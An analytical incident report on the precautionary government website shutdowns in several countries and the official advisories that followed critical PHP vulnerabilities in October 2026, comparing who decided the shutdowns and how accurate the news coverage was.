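The PHP project released the fixes at 13:30 UTC on 21 October, half an hour ahead of schedule and about 22 and a half hours after the leak. It had said it might release them early, and Chainguard's publication had given it a reason to do so, but the packages may simply have been ready. The early release slightly reduced the head start of administrators who had planned to begin at 14:00. By 13:57 Barnes had reported the release and told Laravel users to update that day.

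The release announcement, which Kelly quoted, listed the less common set-ups php-cgi, FrankenPHP and LiteSpeed as affected, as well as mod_php and PHP-FPM.

Few operators seem to have routinely updated their servers quickly. Greig cited an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 disclosed an end-of-life version, almost nine times the 85,000 on the newest releases available before the patch. Most of the rest presumably ran something in between or did not disclose a version. Still, many servers were likely to stay unpatched for days.

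The UK NCSC later changed its advice to take account of this, telling organisations to check systems that had been left exposed for signs of compromise before updating them. An update would fix the flaw, but it would not remove a hidden administrator account or a file that an attacker might already have added to get back in. Checking first does, however, leave the flaw in place for longer.

Updating before checking for an intrusion can also make one harder to find. Installing new packages can destroy evidence because it replaces files and restarts PHP, which clears its memory. An administrator who sees the new version number may then assume the problem is solved.

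The safest way to follow the advice was to disconnect the server, check it, update it and then reconnect it, because the server was not exposed during the check. Where the service had to stay up, an administrator could save a copy of the machine and its logs, update immediately and examine the copy afterwards. This did not strictly follow the UK NCSC's sequence, which put the check before the update, but it kept most of the evidence. It may have been the only practical option for a contractor with fifty council sites.

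Site owners also had to decide how far back to check their systems. Amazon's record suggests going back at least to 17 October, rather than starting from the leak at 15:00 UTC on 20 October. Even a careful check could miss a memory leak, so owners of sensitive systems had reason to replace passwords and keys whatever they found. Owners who had taken their sites offline on Tuesday night had a shorter period to check, but it still included the days before.

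## Shutdowns in the Netherlands, Finland, France and Belgium, 21 October

On Wednesday 21 October, public bodies in the Netherlands, Finland, France and Belgium switched off some of their websites as a precaution. The Dutch and Finnish shutdowns began hours before the patch came out at 15:30 Amsterdam time (16:30 in Helsinki). Officials in both countries said they had no sign that attackers had used the flaws against these sites.

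The countries differed in who decided on the shutdowns. In Finland, the state's IT provider shut down services for government agencies, and in France the Interior Ministry disconnected the websites of its local offices. Dutch public bodies mostly decided for themselves, but a private company switched off a service that more than 100 local and regional authorities used.

### Separate decisions in the Netherlands

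The justice minister, Van Weel (2026), told parliament in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kathmann* that NCSC-NL, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, had advised organisations to weigh the risks and decide for themselves whether to take their systems offline. They were to put the safety and continuity of critical processes first. As with CERT-EU's wording, two careful organisations could follow this advice and reach opposite decisions.

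An international partner had told NCSC-NL about the flaws, according to a ministerial letter of 22 October, *Kwetsbaarheden in Hypertext Preprocessor (PHP)* (1848.nl, 2026). This makes it somewhat more likely that the Netherlands knew about them before the leak, but the partner could also have passed this on during the evening of 20 October.

The Dutch House of Representatives took its website down as a precaution. Its spokesman said attackers might be able to take control of the server, according to Dagblad010's *Website Tweede Kamer uit voorzorg offline om kwetsbaarheden PHP* (2026). The same article listed the Coast Guard's site as unavailable. *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported early that afternoon that the data protection authority's site was also offline. The House and the data protection authority are independent of the ministries,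 so a minister probably could not have ordered either site offline.

The websites of at least 13 of the 25 Dutch safety regions, which run the fire service and prepare for disasters, were offline by 15:15, according to Hart van Nederland's running news report *LIVE* (2026). The regions have similar duties and could all read the same advice, so differences in their software, suppliers and caution probably explain why some websites were offline and others were not. The report covered the regions' websites, not their emergency services.

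The website of Rijkswaterstaat, which manages the national roads and waterways, was back online by the evening. Until then, drivers could not see its full overview of current traffic, according to Dagblad010's *Diverse websites weer online na beveiligingslek in PHP* (2026).

It is unclear how far the shutdown reached into central government. Dagblad010's *Van Weel* (2026), a story from the Dutch news agency ANP, stated that the websites of central government organisations were reachable. That cannot have been true of all of them, because the website of NCSC-NL, which belongs to the Ministry of Justice and Security, was still down at 17:40, according to Claims Journal's *US Urges Fix for Widely Used Software After Critical Alerts* (2026), a Bloomberg report. ANP may have meant only the ministries' own sites. The next day, the MP Kathmann asked the government in *Het offline halen van belangrijke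 websites door een cyberkwetsbaarheid* (2026) which official sites had gone offline and how this had affected the public, which suggests that there was no complete public list at that point.

### DigiD and MijnOverheid

Gore-Langton listed DigiD and MijnOverheid among the sites that had gone offline. People in the Netherlands use the DigiD login to identify themselves to public bodies online. MijnOverheid is a personal government page where they can check the data held about them and deal with matters such as work and housing. The government agency Logius runs both.

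The report was right about MijnOverheid, which Logius confirmed it had taken down as a precaution. It was only partly right about DigiD. The DigiD website was closed for most of the day, but the login screen that other websites use kept working, according to Nieuws.nl's *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk* (2026). People could therefore still log in to other services that were online.

The difference mattered because a login outage would have cut people off from every service that depends on it, including services that don't use PHP. The login probably stayed up because it ran on a separate system from the website and only the website needed PHP. Prime Minister Rob Jetten may have added to the confusion that afternoon by writing on X that "websites" such as DigiD and MijnOverheid would return once it was safe. This was accurate, but many people probably think of DigiD as the login.

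Reports also conflict on when DigiD's website returned. Nieuws.nl reported at 20:43 that it was back, while Dagblad010 reported at 23:26 that it was still offline. Nieuws.nl is more likely to be right, because the Dagblad010 story describes the situation at around 19:00. Dagblad010's own website had been offline that day, so the newspaper was probably publishing older agency copy late.

### How NCSC-NL kept its advice available

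NCSC-NL replaced its own website with a short holding page on a day when more people than usual needed its advice. It could do so with fairly little disruption because it publishes its security advisories on a separate site.

The English version, NCSC-NL's *Our website is temporarily unavailable*, explained that the centre had gone offline as a precaution because of vulnerabilities in PHP. Notices on several other large Dutch sites mentioned only "maintenance", according to Hart van Nederland's *Digitale systemen van overheden en hoger onderwijs uit voorzorg offline* (2026). Unlike those notices, NCSC-NL's disclosed the risk and gave administrators a good reason to check their own servers.

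The page directed people to several other places, depending on what they needed:

| Channel | Use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate advisory site | Updates on the flaws | In Dutch only |
| LinkedIn and NCSC-NL's online community | News and questions | Less suitable for urgent help |
| Customer portal | Organisations that use NCSC-NL's incident-response services | Closed to everyone else |
| Email | Urgent help, day and night | Of little use to someone whose own email is down |
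| Telephone | Help from a person | Office hours only |

In the Dutch version of its notice, *Onze website is tijdelijk niet beschikbaar*, NCSC-NL later announced that patches were available and linked to a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. There it published technical information and was compiling a list of software products that use PHP, to show which were vulnerable. The list would help with the first step in most of the official advice, finding out where PHP was running.

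The holding page probably did not use PHP. The addresses of its two language versions end in ".html", which usually means the server sends a ready-made file. A holding page that ran on PHP would have left the server exposed.

The separate advisory site was most useful just after the patch came out, because NCSC-NL expected to publish its advice within an hour of the release and its main site was still down two hours after it. The centre warned that repairs could take minutes to hours, or longer for some versions of PHP. Its deputy director, Corine Schipper-Derkse, said a second update might be needed if the first did not solve everything. PHP did need further security releases in November.

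Other agencies could copy this arrangement, but they would have to set up the advisory site and tell people about it before an emergency. The site must not share a vulnerable server with the main site.

### Notubiz and its customers

The Dutch company Notubiz runs a system that municipalities, provinces and water boards use to share official information with their elected members and the public. The company had switched the system off by 10:51 on Wednesday, according to Nieuws.nl's *Raadsinformatie van overheden offline om waarschuwing PHP* (2026). The patch came more than four and a half hours later. Notubiz called the shutdown a precaution and said it had no indication of a breach. Its customers included The Hague, Almere, Breda and Haarlem, and the provinces of Overijssel, Gelderland and Friesland.

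The number of authorities that lost the service is uncertain. ANP put it at more than 100, while Bloomberg found that Notubiz claimed 254 local authorities as customers on its website. The Netherlands has about 340 municipalities, 12 provinces and 21 water boards, so 100 would be a little over a quarter of them and 254 about two-thirds. The larger figure may include customers of products that Notubiz left running, or ANP's may have been a cautious round number. "More than 100" is the safer figure because both reports support it.

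Notubiz ran the system, so in practice its customers could not overrule the shutdown, even if a municipality wanted to keep its council papers online.

This gave small municipalities the same protection as The Hague, at the same time, even if none of their staff understood the flaws. But Notubiz could not easily take account of each customer's circumstances. A council due to meet that evening had a much better reason to keep its papers available than one with no meetings scheduled, but both lost access.

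The whole system was back by 10:13 on Thursday. A spokesperson said that Notubiz had tested it thoroughly and found no misuse, according to Nieuws.nl's *Raadsinformatie van overheden weer online na beveiligingslek PHP* (2026). Municipalities' own websites had also gone offline, but most returned on Wednesday. Some residents may therefore have been able to use their municipality's website that evening but not read what the council was about to discuss.

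### When the Dutch sites returned

Several of the best-known sites were back within hours of the patch, but others stayed down until Thursday or later. Times in the table are in Dutch local time.

| Website or service | Last report of it offline, or of its return | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MijnOverheid | Back by the evening of 21 October | Dagblad010 |
| Rijkswaterstaat | Back by the evening of 21 October | Dagblad010 |
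| DigiD's website | Back by 20:43 on 21 October | Nieuws.nl |
| House of Representatives | Still offline at 17:40 on 21 October | Claims Journal |
| NCSC-NL's main site | Still offline at 17:40 on 21 October | Claims Journal |
| Notubiz | Fully back by 10:13 on 22 October | Nieuws.nl |
| Some court websites | Back on the morning of 22 October | Nieuws.nl |

The main court website, where people can look up judgments, stayed online throughout Wednesday. The data protection authority stayed offline longer than most and was still down on Thursday, according to PowNed's *Geen 'actief misbruik' van PHP-lek volgens NCSC, diverse websites toch nog offline* (2026).

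Van Weel said on Wednesday afternoon that there were no signs of active misuse, and NCSC-NL's director, Matthijs van Amelsfort, said the same that night in Nieuws.nl's *NCSC* (2026). On Thursday, PowNed reported rising internet traffic, which could mean that attackers were looking for vulnerable sites.

These statements, like the similar Australian one, are compatible with the early attacks that Cloudflare had reported. They are reasonable evidence that Dutch public bodies had not suffered a wave of obvious break-ins, but much weaker evidence that nobody had read a server's memory.

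### Finland: how much did Valtori switch off?

Valtori, the Finnish government's IT provider, announced on Wednesday that it was shutting down public online services of the state administration. Shortly after 13:00, about three hours before the patch, its director general, Hannu Naumanen, told the news agency STT that the shutdown had begun. The National Land Survey's website was already down. According to Demokraatti's *Valtori* (2026), the provider said it was protecting the services and that the outage was not caused by a break-in or any use of the flaws.

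Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the transport and communications agency Traficom, had issued a warning earlier that day. In the early afternoon there was no known active exploitation, but that could change quickly.

Bloomberg reported that Finland was taking "all public-facing internet services" offline, but the Finnish reports do not support "all". STT's account of Valtori's announcement has no equivalent word, and it puts "online services" in a grammatical form that Finnish normally uses for an indefinite number of things. That form can also describe an action still under way, so the grammar is not conclusive. But Naumanen declined to say which services the shutdown covered, and the question would probably not have come up if it had covered all of them. The evidence supports only that Valtori took down a large number of state services. Bloomberg's version may have come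 from an English translation that lost the distinction.

Valtori was not responsible for every public website that went down in Finland. Tilvis and Korpela's *Suuri joukko verkkopalveluita oli keskiviikkona nurin ja käyttöön otettiin isoja korjaustoimia* (2026) reported that the City of Oulu's website was offline, and Lapin Kansa's *Moni verkkopalvelu oli keskiviikkona nurin vakavan tietoturvauhan vuoksi* (2026) reported problems with library sites. These probably resulted from separate local decisions, since cities and most public libraries are part of local government.

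By 18:00 on Wednesday, an hour and a half after the release, Valtori had begun installing the patch. It then warned that restoring everything could take weeks because it had to test each system carefully after the update, as Demokraatti's *Valtorilta ikävä ilmoitus* (2026) reported on Thursday. On Friday, about two days after the release, Naumanen said that the significant systems affecting the public had been repaired, according to Lapin Kansa's *Valtori* (2026). Naumanen's statement did not cover less important systems, some of which may well have taken longer.

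### France and Belgium

The French Interior Ministry disconnected the websites of the prefectures, the offices that represent the central government in each part of the country. In a statement quoted in Notimerica's *EEUU evalúa ya el impacto de la vulnerabilidad PHP en sus instituciones* (2026), the ministry called this a precaution and said the sites would stay offline until "the developer" had rolled out a security update.

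"The developer" could have meant the PHP project, which had released its patch by the time Notimerica published the statement at 17:45. It could also have meant whoever maintains the prefecture sites, who would still have needed to install and test the patch. The second reading would explain why the sites were still down more than two hours after the release. The statement covered the prefectures, so it is not evidence that the ministry took down its own main website.

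The prefectures answer to the central government, so the ministry could act for all of them at once. In this respect France was closer to Finland than to the Netherlands. The ministry also said more clearly than Valtori what it had switched off, since anyone who needed a prefecture could tell from one sentence that its site was affected.

Notimerica reported that Belgium had confirmed the voluntary suspension of official services and that government websites were down, but it named no service or agency. "Voluntary" suggests that the owners chose to disconnect and were not forced offline by attackers. It is unclear whether one central body made the decision or several agencies acted separately. Belgium can be counted among the countries with government takedowns, but there is no good basis for comparing the size of its shutdown with the others.

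### Universities, hospitals and companies

Many of the other European sites that went offline that day did not belong to governments. Bloomberg named the University of Freiburg in Germany and the University of Vienna in Austria, which are public universities but manage their own websites. Their shutdowns do not show that the German or Austrian government took anything offline.

In the Netherlands, SURF switched off parts of the computer network it runs for universities, colleges, teaching hospitals and research institutes. The network was available again by late afternoon, and SURF expected all its services to be back by Thursday morning. Several hospitals' websites and the website and app of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws also went offline and returned that evening. A supermarket chain and two football clubs took their sites down as well.

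Stichting Ambulance Wens, a charity that takes terminally ill people on a last outing, had its website back that evening but at around 19:00 still could not open its digital schedule of upcoming trips. Yourhosting, a hosting company, was still switching its systems back on step by step on Thursday and asked customers for patience. Its customers, like the municipalities that used Notubiz, had to wait for their supplier to restore service.

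### Who decided, and who could reverse it

Valtori's central shutdown could protect even agencies that had no competent administrator at work that morning. The disadvantage is that one organisation must then test a long list of systems and choose which to restore first. That may partly explain why Valtori warned that restoration could take weeks, while several large Dutch sites returned the same evening. However, the Finnish systems may also have been older or more numerous, and Valtori's warning was about the slowest cases.

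Because owners decided separately, each could consider the consequences of a shutdown. Logius could close DigiD's website and keep the login running, and the courts could keep their main site online while others were down. But this approach works only if every owner notices the warning and acts on it. Hartholt (2026) reported in *Tientallen gemeentelijke websites nog kwetsbaar na groot PHP-lek* that more than 50 Dutch municipal websites were possibly still vulnerable two days later.

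Valtori and Notubiz had similar practical power because each ran systems that public bodies relied on, but they are accountable in different ways. Valtori is part of the state, so ministers can give it instructions and parliament can question them about the result. A municipality controls Notubiz mainly through its contract. If the contract does not specify when the supplier may switch the service off, how quickly it must warn its customers and who decides when to restore it, the municipality has to settle those questions with the supplier during an emergency.

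## Shutdowns in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, 21 to 22 October

Officials in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia confirmed that government websites were offline on 21 or 22 October, but named very few. The British government said 32 services were unavailable but declined to list them. A Canadian minister said "some" federal sites were down. In Australia, it is hard to tell which sites had failed and which their owners had switched off.

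The patch came out at 14:30 on Wednesday in London, 09:30 in Ottawa and 00:30 on Thursday in Canberra. Some Australian sites were down by then. The earliest Canadian shutdown with a known time began more than two hours after the release, so the lack of a patch was not the reason for it.

### Thirty-two British services

Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, told the House of Lords on Thursday 22 October that "32 Government services are unavailable and four are partially unavailable", according to Ingham's *Minister says 32 government services offline over PHP security flaw* (2026). Ingham published the quotation at 14:20, so Lloyd spoke less than 24 hours after the patch came out.

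Lloyd presented the figure as "the information I have". It was a count at one moment, so it would not have included any service that went down on Wednesday and returned before Lloyd spoke. The number of services affected over the two days was probably higher.

Lloyd counted services, but some news outlets reported them as websites, as in BriefTea's *32 UK government websites taken offline over serious flaw in PHP code*. The two counts can differ because a website can carry several services and a service can depend on several websites. The British figure is therefore hard to compare with those in Dutch reports, which mostly gave the number of websites or of authorities that had lost a supplier's system.

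Lloyd said the disruption had "largely resulted from precautionary measures" to protect systems during the updates. The word "largely" implies that a few services may have gone down for other reasons, such as an update that broke older code or a supplier that switched off a shared server.

Downing Street's spokeswoman told reporters that "no large public-facing critical services" were affected. That statement does not cover services that are small, internal or not critical, such as a licensing system for a small trade or a database that only social workers can open. Such services could still matter a great deal to the people who use them. But if people had been unable to claim benefits or file tax returns, journalists would probably have noticed within hours.

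The British government's use of GOV.UK may have limited the damage. Most ministries publish on this shared site, whose code is mainly in Ruby rather than PHP. The 32 services were more likely to be on separate sites that departments and agencies had set up themselves.

The spokeswoman also said it was not "standard practice" to list the affected services. There is a reasonable case for this, since attackers could use a list to find public bodies that ran PHP and had been slow to patch it, then try those sites as soon as the sites came back online. But anyone could already see that a site was down, and people who needed it could not tell whether to wait an hour or telephone someone. The French Interior Ministry had said which group of sites it was disconnecting without revealing much about their servers. The British government could have published something similar, perhaps with a telephone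 number for each service.

### The named British cases

The Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that produces the official forecasts for the British economy and public finances, took its website offline. Oxfordshire County Council and Hillingdon Council, in west London, did the same. Xinhua, citing Sky News, reported that all three homepages were accessible by early Thursday afternoon.

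The three owners had begun to restore their sites within about a day of the patch. Some services may still have been down even where the homepage was working, because councils often use separate suppliers for payments, planning applications and library accounts, and each supplier had its own PHP servers to check.

The OBR's readers lost access to forecasts and reports, which few people need urgently. The councils' sites matter to more people. English parents apply to their council for a secondary school place by 31 October, so a ten-day outage could have caused trouble for families in Oxfordshire and Hillingdon. An outage of about a day probably caused very little, and the application forms may have been on a different system.

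The two councils were probably not among Lloyd's 32, since local authorities are separate from central government. The OBR could have been, depending on how officials drew up the list and whether its site was still down when they did. The only British public bodies known by name may therefore provide little information about the services Lloyd was counting. It is unclear when the last of those services returned.

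There was no public evidence of a break-in at any of them. Downing Street said that a service being offline "does not mean they were hacked". Ollie Whitehouse, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer, said on Thursday that there were "no indications" of an intrusion, according to BriefTea's summary of the Guardian's live coverage. It is unclear whether he meant government systems or the whole country. His statement came early and could not rule out a memory leak.

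The British government had more warning than most website owners. According to Ingham, Lloyd said OpenAI had briefed the UK NCSC "last week", which puts the briefing at least two days before the leak. Downing Street said that work to find and fix exposed systems had "already taken place across Government". Yet 32 services were still unavailable on Thursday. The early work may have kept many more services online, or the briefing may not have reached the people who ran the smaller sites. It is impossible to tell which without knowing how many government services depended on PHP.

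### Did the British government order sites offline?

The official statements do not support the headline of McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026), which suggests that the government instructed website owners to take their sites offline.

The UK NCSC had asked organisations only to "consider" disconnecting, and only if they could not update or put temporary protections in place quickly enough. Lloyd referred to precautionary measures and Downing Street to "security work", but neither mentioned an order.

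An order is also unlikely to explain the named cases. County and borough councils run their own websites, and the OBR is independent of ministers in its work. The summary under McElroy's headline says the BBC and municipalities had joined a "rush to protect services", which fits voluntary shutdowns better than an order. The BBC would have had strong reasons to object if ministers had told it to close its websites.

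Government departments may have received a private instruction to shut down services. Lloyd referred to "precautionary measures taken" without saying who took them. It could have been each department's own IT managers, a supplier, or someone at the centre of government. Such an instruction would explain some or all of the 32 service shutdowns, but not those at the councils.

The difference affects who was responsible for reopening the sites. Finland's Valtori had switched off services centrally, so people could ask its director general when they would return. If 32 British services went down because of perhaps twenty separate decisions, nobody at the centre could have promised a date for all of them, and Lloyd may have had to ring round for the figure she gave the Lords.

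### Canada's federal websites

At 13:21 Ottawa time on 21 October, almost four hours after the patch became available, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, announced on X that some federal websites were temporarily offline. *Canadian government shuts down some websites amid global cybersecurity scare* (McLauchlan, 2026) quotes the post, and the time comes from the post's ID number.

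Solomon described the shutdown as a precaution to protect "government systems and Canadians' information". He said it followed guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, as Morrison (2026) reported in *Some government websites taken down in response to security risk*. The centre had therefore advised departments by early Wednesday afternoon, perhaps privately. The word "guidance" suggests that departments had a choice, but a department that ignored it would have had to explain why if attackers then broke in.

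Solomon announced the shutdown after the fix had come out, though the sites may have gone down earlier in the day. Disconnecting them after the release still made sense, because unpatched servers were probably in more danger by then and departments needed time to test the update.

Solomon said the sites would return "once patches are applied", but gave no date (Beauchemin, 2026, *Canadian apps and government websites go offline to ward off online danger*). He also did not mention searching for intruders, which the UK NCSC recommended before updating any system that had been left exposed. Canadian departments may have carried out such checks without Solomon mentioning them in a short post.

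Some of the sites were still down the next day. The office of the government's chief information officer, which oversees federal IT, said that updates were still being installed, that some websites might be unavailable or disrupted, and that staff were working to restore access as quickly and securely as possible. Morrison's *Some government websites still down in response to security risk* (2026) carried the statement at 14:02 Ottawa time on Thursday, more than 24 hours after Solomon's post and more than 28 hours after the patch was released.

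The disruption lasted at least a day for some federal sites, but it is unclear when it ended or which sites these were. Almost nobody was inconvenienced if they were mostly archives of old consultations, but some people lost a day in which they could have applied for permits or grants if the sites included those forms.

Canada had shut down government websites before. In April 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, the tax agency closed its website three weeks before the deadline for income tax returns. Two days later the government took down other sites until it had installed and tested patches. The effects on the public were easier to see then, because people knew that the tax site was closed and when their returns were due. In 2026 the government promptly explained the shutdown but said much less about its effects.

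Neither Solomon nor the chief information officer's office reported a break-in, and both described the shutdown as a precaution. There may have been no break-in, but they could hardly have checked every server in the first two days. No public report has linked the Canadian shutdowns to a successful attack.

### Montreal and Quebec

In Canada, Montreal's transit authority, the STM, closed its website just before noon on Wednesday and told CTV News that this was a precaution. After 14:00, according to Beauchemin, it redirected visitors to a new version of the site at a different address, where they could check the network's service status.

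Passengers were without the website for a little over two hours. As far as is known, trains and buses did not depend on it, but passengers checking for delays at lunchtime would have had to look elsewhere. The replacement's address began with "beta", a label for software still being tested, so the STM was probably already preparing a new website and launched it early. The replacement restored the information passengers needed most, so the STM could leave the old site disconnected while technicians worked on it. A public body without a replacement already in development could have done nearly as well with a plain page of service updates that did not use PHP.

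Quebec's liquor commission, the SAQ, also shut its website and said it had detected no breach. The SAQ belongs to the provincial government and sells most of the province's wine and spirits. Customers could not order or check products online. It is unclear how long the shutdown lasted.

These two cases fall well short of a shutdown across the Quebec government. The STM is a local body, and the SAQ is a state-owned retailer that manages its own website. Quebec went much further in December 2021, when it closed almost 4,000 government websites over Log4Shell and restored them after checking them. A closure on that scale in 2026 would have been very visible, so its absence from the national coverage suggests that none took place. Individual ministries may have taken down a few sites each. Evidence of shutdowns by other provincial governments is lacking.

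### Australia: outages and takedowns

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) made Australia's first official announcement on Wednesday night, reporting an outage. Xinhua's *Australian gov't websites affected by PHP vulnerability* (2026) reports that the affected sites included the website of ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre.

A site may be down because its owner or a hosting company disconnected it, an update went wrong, or someone attacked it. Early news reports did little to distinguish between these causes. The Queenslander's *Government cybersecurity website hit in global flaw* (2026), a report from the Australian news agency AAP, could easily have left readers thinking that hackers had reached the cybersecurity agency.

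A spokesperson for ASD gave the more likely explanation, saying that some organisations had decided to take their websites offline until a patch was available. Information Age reported that a spokesperson for Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said some government sites were unavailable "as work is undertaken to mitigate risks arising from this vulnerability". Together, the statements make it very likely that Australian government bodies switched off sites on purpose, but they do not identify which ones.

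| Website | What is known | Deliberate takedown? |
|---|---|---|
| ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre | ASD reported it among the outages on Wednesday night | Likely, but ASD called it an outage |
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | Unavailable on Thursday morning, then back soon after | Likely |
| Jobs and Skills Australia | Unavailable on Thursday morning, then back soon after | Likely |
| Taxation Office, Health Department, media regulator | Limited "to varying degrees", according to local media | Unclear |

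ASD said it was "aware of an outage" on its own website, which is puzzling because agencies don't usually describe a shutdown they have just ordered that way. Someone else may have made the decision. The Department of Finance runs GovCMS, a shared Drupal service for government websites, and a shutdown at a shared host of this kind could have taken several agencies offline before their press offices knew why. This is a guess, and ASD may instead have issued a cautious statement late at night before it had the facts.

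The sites of the tax office, the health department and the media regulator are harder to classify because people could still use parts of them. An owner who wanted to keep all traffic away from PHP would normally disconnect the whole site, but an owner with several servers could disconnect only those that ran PHP. New firewall rules that blocked ordinary visitors, or an update in progress, could also have made parts of a site unavailable.

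For the sites with known times, the disruption lasted overnight and into Thursday morning. Information Age could not open the sites of the Bureau of Statistics or Jobs and Skills Australia that morning, but both were back before it published its report at 12:09. The patch had arrived at half past midnight, so both agencies restored their sites within about twelve hours, most of which fell outside office hours.

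ASD was slower to announce the patches. The ID number of its post saying they were available dates it to 09:51 on Thursday in Canberra, more than nine hours after the release. An administrator who followed the PHP project directly would have known much sooner, but a small agency that relied on ASD could have started its working day unaware that a fix was out. On Thursday afternoon, Xinhua was still reporting that ASD wanted organisations to prepare for patches "as they become available".

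The outages at the two sites that were fully down probably did little harm. The Bureau of Statistics publishes figures such as prices and population, and Jobs and Skills Australia publishes research on the labour market. Most of the economists and journalists who use them could wait until lunchtime. The problems at the Taxation Office were potentially more serious, because Australians who prepare their own tax returns normally have to file them by 31 October. It is unclear whether the limits affected filing, which people mostly do through a separate online account.

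ASD's own site was offline only briefly, but the outage may have mattered more than that suggests because the agency had published its PHP alert there. Administrators looking for the alert on Wednesday night may have found nothing. ASD could still post on X, but a post has room for only a summary. NCSC-NL had avoided this problem by keeping its advisories on a separate site.

There was no evidence of intrusion at any of the Australian sites, and neither spokesperson suggested that attackers had caused the outages.

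### How many countries took government sites offline

There is reasonably good evidence that government bodies in eight countries took sites offline as a precaution. In six of them, a public body, minister or official spokesperson confirmed it. For Belgium and Denmark, the evidence comes from news reports that do not identify the sites.

The evidence for the Danish case comes from *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The article carried a Reuters story with a summary that listed the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments. The other three cases are well documented, so there is no particular reason to doubt Reuters on Denmark.

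| Country | Basis for counting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | NCSC-NL and other public bodies confirmed their own takedowns | MijnOverheid |
| Finland | Valtori announced the shutdown | State online services |
| France | The Interior Ministry announced the shutdown | Prefecture websites |
| United Kingdom | Lloyd's statement to the House of Lords | Office for Budget Responsibility |
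| Canada | Solomon's announcement | SAQ, at provincial level |
| Australia | Statements by ASD's and Burke's spokespersons | None confirmed as deliberate |
| Belgium | Notimerica reported official confirmation | None identified |
| Denmark | Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle | None identified |

Australia's official confirmation is the weakest of the six, because ASD's spokesperson referred to "organisations" and Burke's spokesperson explained why the sites were unavailable but did not quite say that anyone had switched them off. France's shutdown may have been larger than the example suggests. Xinhua, again relaying Sky News, reported that the Interior Ministry had put all its websites into preventive maintenance, not only those of the prefectures.

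The origin is unclear for the claim that takedowns occurred in Canada, the United Kingdom and at least seven other countries. The cases above support only six others. The claim may well be right, but it needs a confirmed takedown in at least one more country.

*В 13 странах отключили государственные сайты из-за уязвимости PHP* (2026), a report by the Russian tabloid Life.ru, gave a longer list. It put the number of countries at 13 or more and named the Netherlands, Finland, Belgium, Austria, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Latvia, Slovakia, the United States, France, Germany, the Czech Republic and Japan. It left out Australia. It also left out Canada, although Solomon's post was more than four hours old when the report appeared. Adding those two would bring the total to 15.

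That total is almost certainly too high, at least on the evidence Life.ru gave. Its report mixed government sites with those of broadcasters, universities and football clubs. The only German and Austrian institutions it mentioned were universities, and for Latvia it named the public radio. For the United States it described official warnings but no government website going offline. None of these is a government takedown, though the same countries may have had some that Life.ru did not describe.

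Japan is a closer case. *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which appears to be a reposted wire story, described emergency shutdowns of "banking, airline, rail, tax and government services from Tokyo to Helsinki". A shutdown in Tokyo could have been at a private bank or railway rather than a government service. The title of Washenko's *Government websites in the EU and Canada taken offline over PHP vulnerability* (2026) is too broad to help with the European cases, since "the EU" could mean several member states or the EU's own institutions.

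Slovakia is the most likely ninth country. Life.ru linked to its own separate report about government websites going offline there, which suggests that it had evidence beyond a name in a list. A statement from a Slovak ministry or agency would settle the question. Shutdowns in small countries may also have been reported only in the local press, in languages few international reporters read, so the true number could be well above eight.

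## The NSA alert and US federal orders, 21 to 29 October

No American government website is confirmed to have gone offline as a precaution against the PHP flaws. US agencies published advice on 21 October, after the patch came out. CISA issued the first public order of the American response on Monday 26 October, giving federal civilian agencies until Thursday to fix the flaws.

### What the NSA recommended

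The NSA (2026) recommended critical patches for PHP in a press release of 21 October labelled "Advisory". It described the patch as already released, so it must have published the text after 09:30 in Washington (13:30 UTC).

The NSA asked all users to make an immediate inventory, "where feasible", of hardware and software that relied on vulnerable versions of PHP. Some storage boxes and other office devices have a settings page that runs on PHP, and these are easy to overlook because their owners may not think of them as websites.

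It also asked organisations to install patches from the PHP project and other suppliers. The PHP project's patch fixed ordinary web servers, but an office device or packaged product usually needs an update from its own maker. The NSA expected more of these updates to follow and told organisations to stay alert "in the coming weeks". An organisation that updated its main website on Wednesday afternoon might therefore still have had other updates to install in November.

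While suppliers were preparing their updates, organisations were to consider three further measures. One was to log more network activity, which makes a break-in easier to detect and investigate. The extra logs would only cover the period after they were switched on, so organisations could not use them to check whether an attacker had already visited on 17 October, the day of the attempt on Amazon's decoy.

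Another was to replace end-of-life PHP services, which the NSA wrote would "not be compatible with patching". This was slightly too strong, since some Linux distributors patch old versions themselves. KIRO 7's *NSA warns bugs in coding language expose government websites to potential attacks* (2026) reproduced the PHP Foundation's note that these distributors and other long-term support companies had received the patches in advance. An organisation with such a supplier could patch its old PHP instead of replacing it. Other organisations could not, and a replacement could take weeks.

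The NSA's last recommendation was to take a system offline "until it can be fully mitigated" if it could not be updated immediately. The UK NCSC had used the same phrase before the patch, but had asked organisations only to "consider" disconnecting. The NSA may have borrowed the wording, or the two agencies may have worked from a shared draft.

The condition was much easier to apply than it had been in Europe the night before, when nobody could update. By the time the NSA published its alert, an administrator could try to install the patch and disconnect the server if that failed.

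The NSA described the danger less carefully. It wrote that servers running affected versions "are exploitable" and that the flaws did not lie in a site's configuration. The flaws were in PHP itself, but the risk still depended on how a server ran PHP, and researchers had found mod_php the easiest to attack. Administrators with many servers and little time would have been better off knowing which to patch first.

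### Was it an emergency alert to businesses?

The NSA addressed the release to "organizations" and "all users" without singling out companies, and it did not use the word "emergency", so descriptions of the release as an "emergency alert" to businesses do not match its text. The NSA also had no power to make private companies act on the release.

Some of the press coverage stated the advice more firmly than the release did. Rijo shortened it in a picture caption to "NSA says take unpatched servers offline", which leaves out the condition. The omission matters much more for a server that an administrator could patch in ten minutes than for one that nobody can patch for a week.

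KIRO 7 emphasised the risk to US government websites and said the advice to go offline came from the PHP Foundation. The NSA had given similar advice, and its release covered more than government systems. KIRO 7 also reported that site owners should "update their code", which could have misled some of them, because they needed to update PHP itself.

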